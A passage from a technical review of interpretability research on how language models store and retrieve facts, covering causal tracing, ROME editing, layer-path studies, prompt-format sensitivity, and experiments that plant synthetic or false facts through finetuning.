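C describes the keys that the layer normally receives, estimated from Wikipedia text. Λ is proportional to the difference between the desired value and the one W currently gives. The formula makes k produce the new value while changing the values of other keys as little as possible. On 10,000 test questions, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, and 88.1% of the time when the question was reworded. Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as support for their account of where the model stores facts.

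Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the two kinds of evidence agree for individual facts. They traced 652 CounterFact facts in GPT-J, then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers. They measured an edit by how much of the possible increase in the new, false answer's probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (P after edit − P before edit) / (1 − P before edit)

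Facts with a stronger tracing effect at a layer did not generally have higher rewrite scores when that layer was edited, which suggests that tracing does not find the best place to edit. In GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. Editing methods usually intervene in layers 4 to 9, and edits there worked even though many facts had their strongest tracing effects in other layers.

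| Information used to predict the rewrite score | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of edit layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

A ceiling effect partly explains the size of this contrast. ROME's average rewrite score exceeded 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. The 94.7% probably mostly reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. In those tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points.

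Tracing added the most on an artificial task called Fact Forcing, in which the edit must make the model give the true answer despite noise on the subject. Although this task closely matches the conditions of causal tracing, tracing added only about 3 points.

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) found that editing one fixed layer for a whole dataset usually worked almost as well as editing the best layer for each fact. With GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, edits were 98.7% accurate at the fixed layer and 100% accurate at the individually chosen layers. On a harder dataset of biographies, edits were 82.6% accurate at the fixed layer but only 68.9% accurate at the layer chosen by causal tracing.

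Tracing effects closely match editing success in at least one model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in missing words in any order. The correlation between tracing effects and editing success across layers was 0.98 in one of these models, LLaDA, and 0.33 in another, Dream. This comparison used averages for groups of layers, so it does not contradict the fact-by-fact result of Hase and colleagues.

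These findings mean that the layer with the strongest tracing effect is not necessarily the best one to edit, and that a successful edit does not show that the model stored the fact at the edited layer. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about a different behaviour, truthfulness. When the edits were well optimised, editing randomly chosen attention heads often worked as well as editing the heads that localisation had picked out.

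Despite these findings, causal tracing may still be right about which vectors carry information. Hase and colleagues credit it with revealing the role of the last subject token, and ROME works better on average at that token than at others. The researchers write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," and suggest that a strong edit in one layer can override what several others contribute because every layer adds to the same residual stream.

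Rewording the prompt can also change which layer tracing picks out, as *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found with prompts about the Eiffel Tower. A claim about a specific layer therefore has much less support than the claim about the last subject token.

There is also some doubt about whether the early site holds single facts or general information about the subject. Causal tracing adds noise only to the subject, so it finds where the model processes the subject, which may not be where it selects one fact about it. Consistent with this, *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that after ROME edits in GPT-J, the model kept its earlier answers in only 33% to 37% of tests, nearly all of which asked about another relation of the same subject. Editing the next Olympic host city could also change the answer about the previous one.

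### Several paths through the layers

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers a model needs at the subject's tokens to answer correctly. They call a set of such layers an attribute-computation path, and a path is minimal if removing any layer from it stops the model from answering correctly. They used 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and kept only prompts whose answer was a single token that the model predicted correctly.

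The method combines two kinds of patching. The lock operation takes the subject's vectors after one layer and copies them into all higher layers, so the model stops processing the subject at that point. The later words still pass through every layer.

The isolate operation tests a candidate path. The first layer on the path receives the subject's original token vectors, or embedding, and each later path layer receives the output of the one before it. The skipped layers between them receive vectors from a prompt about another subject, so later words that attend to the subject at a skipped layer get information about the wrong person.

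Hochman and colleagues illustrate the search with the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", whose answer is "German". The second prompt asks about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English.

1. They lock the subject at each layer in turn. Layer 9 is the first at which the model still answers "German", so the path need not go beyond it.
2. They try to jump from the embedding to as high a layer as possible. A jump to layer 5 fails, because the model answers "English". A jump to layer 4 works, so layer 4 joins the path.
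3. They repeat the search from the output of layer 4. The highest layer that works is layer 8.
4. The search ends when locking the output of the latest path layer gives "German", or when the path reaches layer 9.

At each step, the model must also still produce the answer when the subject is locked at layer 9. The search is greedy, meaning it takes the longest available jump each time and never goes back to try a different combination. It finds one minimal path, which may not be the shortest.

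To look for an alternative path, Hochman and colleagues remove the upper limit on the first step and let the path end at any layer. Because the search is biased toward long jumps, it tends to skip the layers of the first path and find a deeper path.

| Average over 2,000 prompts per model | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer at which the subject needs no more processing | 4.61 | 7.97 |
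| Length of the primary path, with embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Length of the alternative path, with embedding | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Last layer of the alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

Because the path lengths count the embedding as one step and the layer numbers start at zero, a primary path uses on average about 4.9 of the first 5.6 layers in Llama and about 7 of the first 9 in Qwen. The claim that several layers take part is well supported in both models. The word "non-contiguous" in the title describes Qwen much better than Llama, where two thirds of the primary paths skip no layers.

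The vector at the end of a path is often not enough by itself to produce the correct answer. Hochman and colleagues inserted it into all higher layers and gave the lower layers vectors for the wrong subject. Llama still answered correctly in 55.5% of cases and Qwen in 44%. In the other cases, the later words also needed information from the subject's vectors at lower layers. This conflicts with a simple picture in which the model builds one complete vector for the subject and attention then extracts the answer from it.

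The alternative paths show that the model can also reach the right answer through other layers. In about a third of prompts, the researchers could join the start of the primary path to the end of the alternative one and still get the right answer. Their search was limited, so they regard their count of alternatives as a lower bound.

Hochman and colleagues are less sure what the alternative paths mean for normal operation. An intervention can force the subject through a deeper path that the model may never use otherwise. They say that the deeper layers may be "degenerate remnants of the training process". In a control experiment, they filled the skipped layers with copies of the subject's own vectors instead of vectors for the wrong subject. The lengths of the paths hardly changed, but the alternative paths ended almost four layers deeper in Llama and almost three in Qwen, so their depth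 depends partly on the intervention.

The lock result also has two readings. Hochman and colleagues take it to mean that the answer is fully available at the subject after a few layers. But the words after the subject still pass through the whole model, so the locked vector might only identify Angela Merkel, and the model might retrieve "German" later, at "is". They tested whether the vectors along each path let the model reproduce the subject's full name, which worked for only 12.9% of primary paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. That counts against the second reading, but a vector could identify a person well enough for retrieval without passing this test.

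Redundancy might explain why tracing and editing disagree. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works if it changes any step the model depends on, even if the fact is not stored there. They ran no edits, so this remains a hypothesis.

### How far the film results agree

GPT-2 XL allows the closest comparison because it was used in the film experiments and by both Meng and colleagues and Geva and colleagues. With invented films, it had the strongest enrichment pathway of the four models and a weak recall pathway. This is the pattern to expect from the three-step account, because attention at the last word has little to extract unless the model has first enriched the subject. Three different methods therefore provide evidence that this model retrieves both finetuned and pretrained facts at the subject.

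The agreement is weaker for newer models. In Gemma and Llama 3.2 1B, finetuned weights at the last word could often retrieve a co-star even when the actor's vectors contained nothing about the invented film. The three-step account does not include this route. The results for Llama 3.1 8B do not show whether natural facts are also retrieved this way, because retrieval can still happen at the last word when the subject is locked.

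Word order also differs. Most prompts that Hochman and colleagues used state the relation first, while the main film prompt starts with the actor's name.

Both lines of work support the claim that more than one route can be enough to retrieve a fact, but they concern different kinds of routes. Nief and colleagues compared retrieval at two places in the sentence, while Hochman and colleagues compared different sets of layers at one place, the subject. A model could have either kind of redundancy without the other. The interventions in both studies show that a route can work, but they don't measure how much the model relies on it in a normal run.

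Claims about layers and parts are harder to compare. In Gemma and Llama, grafting placed most of the recall of new film facts in the last quarter of the layers, while causal tracing in GPT-2 XL peaked about a third of the way up. These results are compatible because grafting located changed weights at the last word, while tracing located useful vectors at the subject. The scoring also differs. In the film experiments, an answer counts as correct if it is among the top five tokens, while Hochman and colleagues require it to rank first.

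Running causal tracing and the lock operation on the models finetuned on invented films would remove the difference in method. If the prompts also matched those for natural facts in form, any remaining difference within one model would more likely come from the facts themselves or from how the model learned them.

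## The same fact asked in different ways

The Eiffel Tower prompts in *KnowledgeDebugger* (July 2026), which describes a tool for exploring tracing and editing methods, show how far rewording can move the layer that causal tracing picks out. Benz and colleagues report these results for GPT-2 XL:

| Prompt | Answer | Traced layer |
|---|---|---|
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
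| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |

These few examples are meant to demonstrate the tool. All the layers lie in a similar region, and the researchers say the variation needs deeper study. If neighbouring layers have nearly equal effects, a small change in the prompt could move the peak by several layers.

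The template's wording can also suggest part of the answer. In both Space Needle prompts, "Seattle" was among the ten most likely words as early as layer 2 or 3, probably because "downtown" suggested it. "Seattle" no longer appeared that early when the researchers moved "downtown" to the start of the sentence. A location found with only one template may therefore reflect the wording of the prompt rather than where the model stores the fact.

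### Different neurons for different wordings

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested the effect of wording on many more facts. For each wording of a fact, they identified the feed-forward neurons that contributed most to the answer. They then measured how far the wordings agreed:

consistency = neurons found for more than one wording / neurons found for any wording

With a fixed cut-off, three localisation methods all classed the same 42% of facts as inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in Llama 2 7B and 77% in Llama 3 8B. These percentages depend on the cut-off, but the overlap was low even for facts classed as consistent, at 16% to 19% in Llama 3 8B.

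Erasing the neurons found for one wording of an inconsistent fact in Llama 3 8B scored 0.34 out of 1 on that wording and 0.04 on the others. Chen and colleagues conclude that, for such facts, the neurons are tied to the query. The modest score on the original wording suggests that the method also missed much of what the model uses to answer it.

Some disagreement between wordings comes from the localisation method. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides a baseline from a different kind of task, in which models rate sentences. In one test, the connections traced before and after rewording the instruction overlapped by about 75%, while those traced from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65% to 70%. Rewording changed the result no more than resampling did. The study traced whole tasks, averaging over many examples, so results for single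 facts may well be less stable.

### Six formats for one fact

Changing the format of a prompt is a bigger change than rewording it, because the model has to do something different with the fact. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (June 2026), Elhelo, Globerson and Geva used six formats: completing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right answer from a list, choosing the wrong one, and judging whether a statement is true. The facts were real and covered five relations, such as countries' capitals and companies' headquarters.

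To find the parts responsible for one fact in one format, Elhelo and colleagues trained a mask, a set of on-off switches for every attention head and feed-forward neuron. They dropped sentence completion from this experiment and added some two-step questions. Training minimises a sum of four terms:

loss = necessity + sufficiency + specificity + β × share of parts selected

- **Necessity:** switching off the selected parts should reduce the answer's probability to chance.
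- **Sufficiency:** when placeholder letters replace the subject, copying in the selected parts' original outputs should restore the answer.
- **Specificity:** neither intervention should affect other formats or other facts.
- **Size:** the weight β favours small sets.

The researchers trained each mask on five wordings and tested it on two others.

| Result | OLMo-2 7B, official languages | Gemma-2 27B, capitals and official languages |
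|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy on the targeted fact and format | 29% to 89% | 10% to 93% |
| Change for the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format | At most 8% | At most 2% |
| Accuracy restored by copying in the selected parts' outputs | 69% to 102% | 49% to 100% |

At first, the researchers did not allow the masks for two formats of the same fact to share any parts. When they lifted this rule, the masks remained almost separate, sharing on average 5% of their combined neurons and 0.6% of their attention heads. Random sets of neurons from the same layers shared 0.4%.

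The low overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the specificity term still penalised any part that mattered to the same fact in another format. The search therefore avoided shared parts even after the rule was removed. The experiment shows that some parts serve one fact in one format, but not how much of the model's retrieval depends on them. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that other parameters may contribute. They also used only facts that the models knew well in every format.

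### Evidence from training and from reasoning

If all formats draw on one store, a fact that becomes available in one format should soon be available in the others. Elhelo and colleagues tested this on 105 saved versions of OLMo-3 7B from different points in its training. They predicted that:

first success on a fact in a format ≤ the later of (first success on that fact in any other format, first competence in this format)

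The prediction failed for 47.9% of 1,031 combinations of fact and format, and for 50.3% in a 32-billion-parameter model. Facts that the model first retrieved in multiple-choice questions took especially long to become retrievable in formats where it had to produce the answer itself.

The researchers counted a model as competent in a format once it could reliably retrieve a quarter of the facts. A model at that stage may still be learning the format, so it could be late to retrieve the remaining facts even if the formats share one store. A second test avoids this problem by using the finished model, where 23% of the variation in the answers' log-probabilities came from particular pairings of fact and format. A general difference in difficulty between formats cannot explain that variation. But some facts could still be harder to retrieve through certain questions even if the model stores each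 fact only once.

The masks were also used to compare direct answers with chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. In Gemma-2 9B, on questions about which country a landmark is in, removing the parts for the format in use lowered direct accuracy by 20% to 72%, but accuracy with reasoning by only 12% to 30%. Removing the parts for whichever other format did the most damage lowered direct accuracy by at most 8%, but accuracy with reasoning by 11% to 31%.

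Elhelo and colleagues infer that reasoning uses parts of the model tied to several formats. The model may plausibly restate a multiple-choice question as a sentence and then complete it. A part that seems necessary when the model must answer immediately may therefore be unnecessary when it can write before answering.

### Learning a fact and learning to retrieve it

A model that fails on a reworded question may have learned the fact poorly, or it may be unable to retrieve it from that form of question. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) separated these explanations by finetuning models in two stages. It mostly used invented capitals and Pythia 410M, a small model.

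1. One model trains on 1,000 capitals in five forms, including "The capital of A is B", "Capital of A: B" and "Name the capital of A: B". Another trains on the same capitals only as statements.
2. Both models then receive identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

Any difference in how well the models retrieve the new capitals must come from the first stage. The table shows the share of 300 new capitals that each model produced correctly.

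| Prompt | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is (the training form) | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |

Both models had learned the new facts, but the first could hardly use them when the prompt took certain forms. It still scored zero on the list form, "- Capital of X:", after four times as much training on the new statements. Changing the colon to "is" raised the score to 94.8%, so the words just before the answer mattered most.

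The model learned something general about the forms in the first stage, which still helped when every country in it had the wrong capital or when it covered currencies instead. The average score across the list form and "The capital of X:" was 68.1% with wrong capitals and 94.4% with currencies, compared with 1.2% after training on statements only.

The size of the problem varied between models. Without the extra forms, list-form accuracy was 4.8% in Llama 3.2 1B but 60.3% in Qwen2.5 1.5B, which had presumably learned more about such lists in pretraining. Jang and colleagues warn that learning facts from natural text may involve additional mechanisms, and that larger models or instruction tuning could change the effect. Their facts came from fixed sentences, so the experiment is more useful for explaining a risk in synthetic studies than for predicting how a model retrieves facts from ordinary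 pretraining text.

### One store with several routes?

Jang and colleagues' results favour a shared store for these planted facts. The model trained on five forms learned the new capitals only as statements, so it had no opportunity to learn a separate copy for the list form, yet it could still retrieve them from a list.

Activation patching supports the same interpretation. In the model trained only on statements, the researchers replaced the vector just before the answer in the list prompt with the vector from the same position in a statement prompt. At layer 4, this raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. A vector from a statement about another country worked almost as well (95.1%), and so did one from a question about currency (94.6%). Neither of these two vectors could have carried the right capital, so the model must have used its weights to retrieve it once it was in a suitable state. The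 reverse swap reduced accuracy on the statement prompt from 99.7% to 2.3%.

There is also evidence that models use shared parts to recall facts learned in pretraining. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) searched for single feed-forward neurons that respond steadily to one entity across prompts about different attributes. In Qwen2.5 7B, 99% of the best candidates were in the first six layers. Reversing and amplifying the Barack Obama candidate's output reduced recall of facts about Obama to 12% of its normal level, but barely affected recall of facts about Donald Trump. Of 200 candidates, 131 passed this kind of test.

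For Obama, most misspellings and rephrasings of the name led to the same neuron, and the researchers found similar stability for acronyms and names in other languages. They had chosen the neurons for their stability across templates, so the new forms of the name and the interventions are more informative than that stability. The effects were weaker in the other six models. Such a neuron also appears to identify the entity rather than hold one fact about it, so several questions about the same entity could share the neuron and still use different parts of the model later on.

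Elhelo and colleagues argue against a shared store with a separate readout for each format. If the model worked this way, removing a readout should harm every fact in that format, and removing the store should harm the fact in every format. Their masks had neither effect, but they had trained the masks to avoid both, so this result doesn't rule out a shared store elsewhere in the model. They add that a readout specific to one fact already encodes which fact it serves, so their conclusion doesn't depend on the distinction between store and readout. The distinction still matters for localisation, because a researcher could mistake such a readout for the place where the model stores the fact.

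The current year is a less typical fact, but it gives a clearer case of separate mechanisms. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compared direct questions about the year with prompts such as "In 1960 there", where the choice between "was" and "is" shows which years the model treats as past. In OLMo-2 7B, the choice of verb depended on vectors at the year in the prompt, in layers 4 to 22. For direct questions, the important words and layers were fairly stable across similar prompts, but they changed with the format and with whether the prompt used "current year" or "date today".

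Weight edits in a smaller OLMo-2 model did not carry over from one way of asking to the other either. Changing the year implied by the verb to 1988 left the stated year at 2023, and editing the stated year left the implied year at 2023. However, the model had learned the verb pattern in pretraining and the stated year mainly in later finetuning, so it may have learned two separate regularities rather than stored one fact in two places.

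Running the mask search on the model that Jang and colleagues trained on five forms would help decide between the readings. If the search found separate parts for a new capital in the list form, those parts would have to be part of the route to the fact, not a second copy learned from lists.

### What a single template can hide

It is especially hard to tell where a model stores a fact when a synthetic dataset has few templates, because a test worded like the training data requires the model both to recall the fact and to handle the sentence form. If removing a part of the model makes it fail the test, that part may store the fact, or it may only let the model respond to that kind of sentence. Testing other facts and other sentence forms helps distinguish these two possibilities.

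| Same fact, other forms | Other facts, same form | Most likely role of the removed part |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Works | Holds the fact or identifies its subject |
| Works | Fails | Handles the question form |
| Works | Works | Serves this fact in this form |
| Fails | Fails | Does something more general |

The film study's question prompt and separate task model address part of this problem, but its test prompts stayed close to its training templates. Some of the late-layer parts it found at the last word could still be adapting the model to those sentence endings, where Jang and colleagues found retrieval to be most sensitive.

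### Facts reached through context

Outside these experiments, questions often come up as part of a situation. Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026), in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, compared direct questions with two-sentence scenarios for 1,742 real facts, in nine models and five languages. In one scenario, a traveller arrives in Germany and heads for the political capital, and the model must name the city. The table shows some of their English results, with accuracy on the direct question first and accuracy in context second.

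| Model | Capital | Native language | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90.2% → 83.0% | 93.8% → 79.2% | 86.8% → 91.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.0% → 89.9% | 95.4% → 92.3% | 93.4% → 93.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.6% → 80.4% | 98.5% → 96.9% | 91.5% → 93.9% |

Context generally lowered accuracy, though the effect varied greatly between relations. Larger Llama and Gemma models were usually less affected, but Gemma 3 12B lost 12 points on capitals. Replacing the invented names of people in the scenarios with real ones had no consistent effect, which is mildly reassuring for studies that use made-up names.

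Some of the failures may not be failures of recall. A model that has to say where a traveller goes might name a large city because travellers often go there. Liu and colleagues also measured only answers, so their results do not show whether context changes which layers or word positions retrieve a fact. Localisation studies that keep only correct answers to short prompts would include the 43 capitals that Gemma 3 12B knew when asked directly but missed in context. These studies would not show how fragile the retrieval of those facts is.

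## Planted facts compared with facts learned in pretraining

A localisation study that uses planted facts assumes that the model handles them much as it handles facts from pretraining. Probes and recall tests provide evidence about this assumption, though neither traces how the model retrieves a fact. Probes test whether a model's internal vectors differ between planted and genuine facts. Recall tests measure how learning new facts affects a model's recall of older ones, and whether the effect depends on the new names being made up.

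### Planting a fact with synthetic documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked how closely planted facts resemble genuine knowledge. Their main method, synthetic document finetuning, trains a model on generated texts that all present a false claim as true:

1. The researchers start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true.
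2. A language model generates documents set in that world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, then critiques and revises them.
3. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, with 40,000 ordinary web texts and finetune a chat model on the mixture. Each synthetic document starts with a fixed tag, which they exclude from the training loss.

These texts vary far more than the film study's ten templates, and most of the facts are small stories rather than single triples. In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They grouped the facts by plausibility, based partly on whether an event fell before or after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends.

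| Category | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training text |
| Before cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

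The probability that the original model gave to the false answers explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures of success. The planting method also mattered, as AlphaEdit, an editing method similar to ROME, mostly failed to change the model's answers to indirectly related questions.

### What the truth probes found

Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe, which separates true statements from false ones, on 200 statements assigning real entities to categories such as company, artist or plant. They applied the probe to multiple-choice questions about the planted facts. A planted fact passed if the probe rated the false answer as true and the true answer as false. Most planted facts passed, but the egregious ones did not.

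Facts that the researchers only stated in the prompt also passed this test, even though the model often abandoned them when challenged. Passing it therefore does not show that the weights store a planted fact in the same way as a genuine one.

A stricter test used adversarial probes. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts together in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and the test also included 20 facts they had not planted. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The training labels marked the planted falsehoods as false, so the probe could use any direction in the vectors that distinguished them.

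The adversarial probes identified most of the 20 planted false facts. They missed all the after-cutoff facts and three of the five before-cutoff facts. The full list contains only five after-cutoff facts, so at most eight of the 20 passed as genuine.

An invented film is most like an after-cutoff fact because nothing in pretraining contradicts it, while a false cast for a real film is closer to a before-cutoff fact. This is mildly encouraging for the film study, although its models learned from templates rather than varied documents. The probes also examined only one layer, after the model had processed the whole statement. Two facts could look alike there even if the model used different computations to process them.

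### Disbelief or writing style?

A probe that detects a planted falsehood may be responding to the synthetic documents that taught it rather than to a sign that the model treats the claim as false. Planted true facts control for this because the model also learned them from synthetic documents, so a probe that only recognised synthetic training would label them false. When the researchers left these facts out, the probe detected more of the before-cutoff facts, though it still largely missed two. Synthetic training therefore leaves a trace that a probe can detect separately from truth.

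Slocum and colleagues also broke a probe's direction down into more interpretable features. Some were expected, such as features for conspiracy theories and false geographical claims. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to whether something was normal or unusual. The synthetic documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text did, and when asked whether it had any surprising beliefs, a model often stated the planted fact. They suggest that the probe relies on this difference in style, which doesn't necessarily indicate disbelief.

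The true facts rule out this reading only if their documents express as much surprise as those for the false facts. There is more reason to call a claim unexpected in a document saying that bakers should use a 450°F oven than in one about something true. Rewriting the false documents in a neutral tone and retraining the probe would help separate style from truth.

Slocum and colleagues replaced the people and institutions in the documents with well-known real ones or believable fictional ones, or removed them, and the model adopted the claims about equally strongly in each case. However, these people and institutions were mostly the sources of the claims rather than their subjects, so the result is only indirect evidence about facts with invented subjects.

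### Traces in unrelated text

Finetuning on a narrow topic can also change how a model processes text about anything else. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 finetuned models, 20 of them trained on synthetic documents about false facts. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts. At the middle layer, they computed the following for each of the first five tokens and averaged it over the texts:

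difference = vector in the finetuned model − vector in the original model

Converting this average into words revealed the topic of the finetuning. For a model trained on false baking advice, the top word was "Culinary". Adding the difference to the model's vectors made it write about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. An automated investigator with access to these traces was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the finetuning than one that could only chat with the models.

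The researchers suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. If every training text has the same topic, a constant push towards that topic lowers the training loss. Removing the push made the models worse on the finetuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly prevented the trace, but in some cases the model learned the target less well.

A film dataset made from ten templates is at least as narrow, so the weights that Nief and colleagues grafted may contain a general bias towards films and actors' names as well as the individual casts. Their task model, trained on similar sentences about other films, controls for much of this bias in some of the experiments on layer parts, but the main position grafts have no such control. Such a bias might also help explain why each pathway alone became weaker when they changed the training recipe, partly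 by adding unrelated text.

Finetuning can also make models worse at telling real names from invented ones. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, call this reality drift. They finetuned chat models on synthetic documents about unusual model behaviours, then measured how likely the models rated unrelated entities to be real. Qwen3 14B rated Harry Potter 1% likely to be real before finetuning and 55% likely afterwards.

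The drift was much smaller when the researchers finetuned the base model, which had completed only pretraining, on the documents and added the resulting weight change to the finished chat model. They also call this grafting, although it adds one fixed weight change instead of switching weights between word positions. The table shows the remaining gap between real and made-up entities, in percentage points.

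| Measure | Original model | Planted in chat model | Planted through base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, direct questions | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct questions | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3 14B, truth probes | 30.0 | 9.7 | 18.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, truth probes | 28.6 | 11.1 | 20.7 |

Planting through the base model made the target entities seem real at least as strongly. On several measures, its results were also closer to those of a model that the researchers trained on the documents before chat-training it themselves, which is the procedure most like pretraining.

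Reality drift complicates probe results. After finetuning, a planted entity may look real only because most invented entities now do. When Nutter and colleagues tried the document tag from Slocum and colleagues, it largely removed the drift but also weakened the behaviour they wanted to plant. Researchers can check for drift in a probe study by including invented names that never appeared in the training documents.

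### Plausible names and random identifiers

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested whether the form of an invented name affects what a model already knows. They taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B between 1,000 and a million facts, each stating that an invented place was in a randomly chosen real country. Some places had plausible names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

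The model learned all the new facts in both conditions. To measure forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues tracked real facts that the model already knew well when finetuning began and that were not in the finetuning data. Accuracy on these facts fell by 39 percentage points from its peak with a million plausible names, but by no more than 4 points at any scale with random identifiers.

The researchers varied the resemblance gradually by replacing one or two tokens of the plausible names with pieces of identifiers. They used cosine similarity to measure how close each kind of name was to real cities in the original model. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

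| 10,000 new places named with | Similarity to real cities, last layer | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Plausible names, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Plausible names, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Plausible names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The similarity existed before finetuning. The place names mattered much more than the answers. With a million facts, plausible place names caused 38 to 41 points of forgetting, while identifiers used as place names caused about 4. This was true whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or identifiers.

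Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as an associative memory, in which the subject's vector is the key, as in ROME. Learning one new fact then changes the scores of the answers for an old subject:

change in an answer's score = learning rate × push from the new fact × overlap of the two keys

If "Bergadena" has a similar key to Milan, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece. As this account predicts, the older entities' vectors at layer 14 of 28 drifted more when the new entities had plausible names (about 11%) than when they had identifiers (5%). The researchers attribute that 5% to learning the question format.

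The account explains the effect of scale less well. According to the theory, interference grows with the number of new facts times the average squared overlap. Given the similarities in the table, a million identifiers should therefore cause more forgetting than 10,000 plausible names, but they caused less. The researchers present the theory as qualitative, and raw similarity may be a poor measure of the overlap that matters.

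### Invented people and real products

The most direct comparison of invented and real new facts comes from Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*. They finetuned OLMo 2 1B in separate runs on two kinds of fact:

- **Invented people:** 250 made-up names, each with a randomly assigned employer, birth city, citizenship and language. The answers were real companies, cities, countries and languages.
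- **Real products:** 1,415 true facts about which company makes a product, none of which the model knew beforehand.

The researchers measured forgetting with 422 CounterFact prompts about older facts. None of the new answers began with the same token as an answer to one of those facts.

| Measure | New facts | Before finetuning | Step 80 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of older facts | Invented people | 87% | 28% | 38% |
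| Recall of older facts | Real products | 87% | 73% | 55% |
| Recall of the new facts | Invented people | – | 3% | 90% |
| Recall of the new facts | Real products | – | 46% | 100% |

Recall of the older facts declined steadily with real products. With invented people, it collapsed when the model had learned almost nothing new, then partly recovered even though the model never saw those facts again. Even after this recovery, recall remained worse than with products.

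Palit and colleagues used simpler models to explain the recovery. In their account, training on the new facts at first pushes the model's vectors in a common direction, towards the new answers. This also moves the vectors for older facts, so the new answers outrank the old ones. Later, the model has to learn which answer belongs to which person. The shared push makes this harder because the model rescales its vectors to a fixed length, so a large shared component shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. Training therefore reduces the push, and many old answers return.

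With real products, the push stays useful because a product's name is a clue to the kind of company that makes it. For example, the name of a car model suggests that the company is a carmaker. There is therefore no reason to expect training to remove the push.

The old facts were largely hidden rather than erased. In a small transformer trained on fictional biographies, recall of the affected facts fell to 12%, but for 86% of them the correct answer still ranked first within its own half of the possible answers. In OLMo at step 80, removing the strongest direction from the change to each weight matrix raised recall of older facts from 28% to 77% after training on people, and from 73% to 88% after training on products. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

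The strongest direction also carried some of the new knowledge. Removing it at step 400 reduced recall of the new facts from 90% to 40% for people and from 100% to 66% for products. The edited models recalled more old facts than the unedited models had when their recall of new facts was the same, so the removal did more than return the models to an earlier stage of training.

Palit and colleagues note that they studied only one pretrained model and that the two kinds of new fact differ in other ways. Each person had four attributes and each product had one, and there were 66 possible answers for people and 407 for products. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of inventing a name. Randomly assigning the manufacturers to the real products would be a cleaner test, because it would keep the names and answers but remove the hints.

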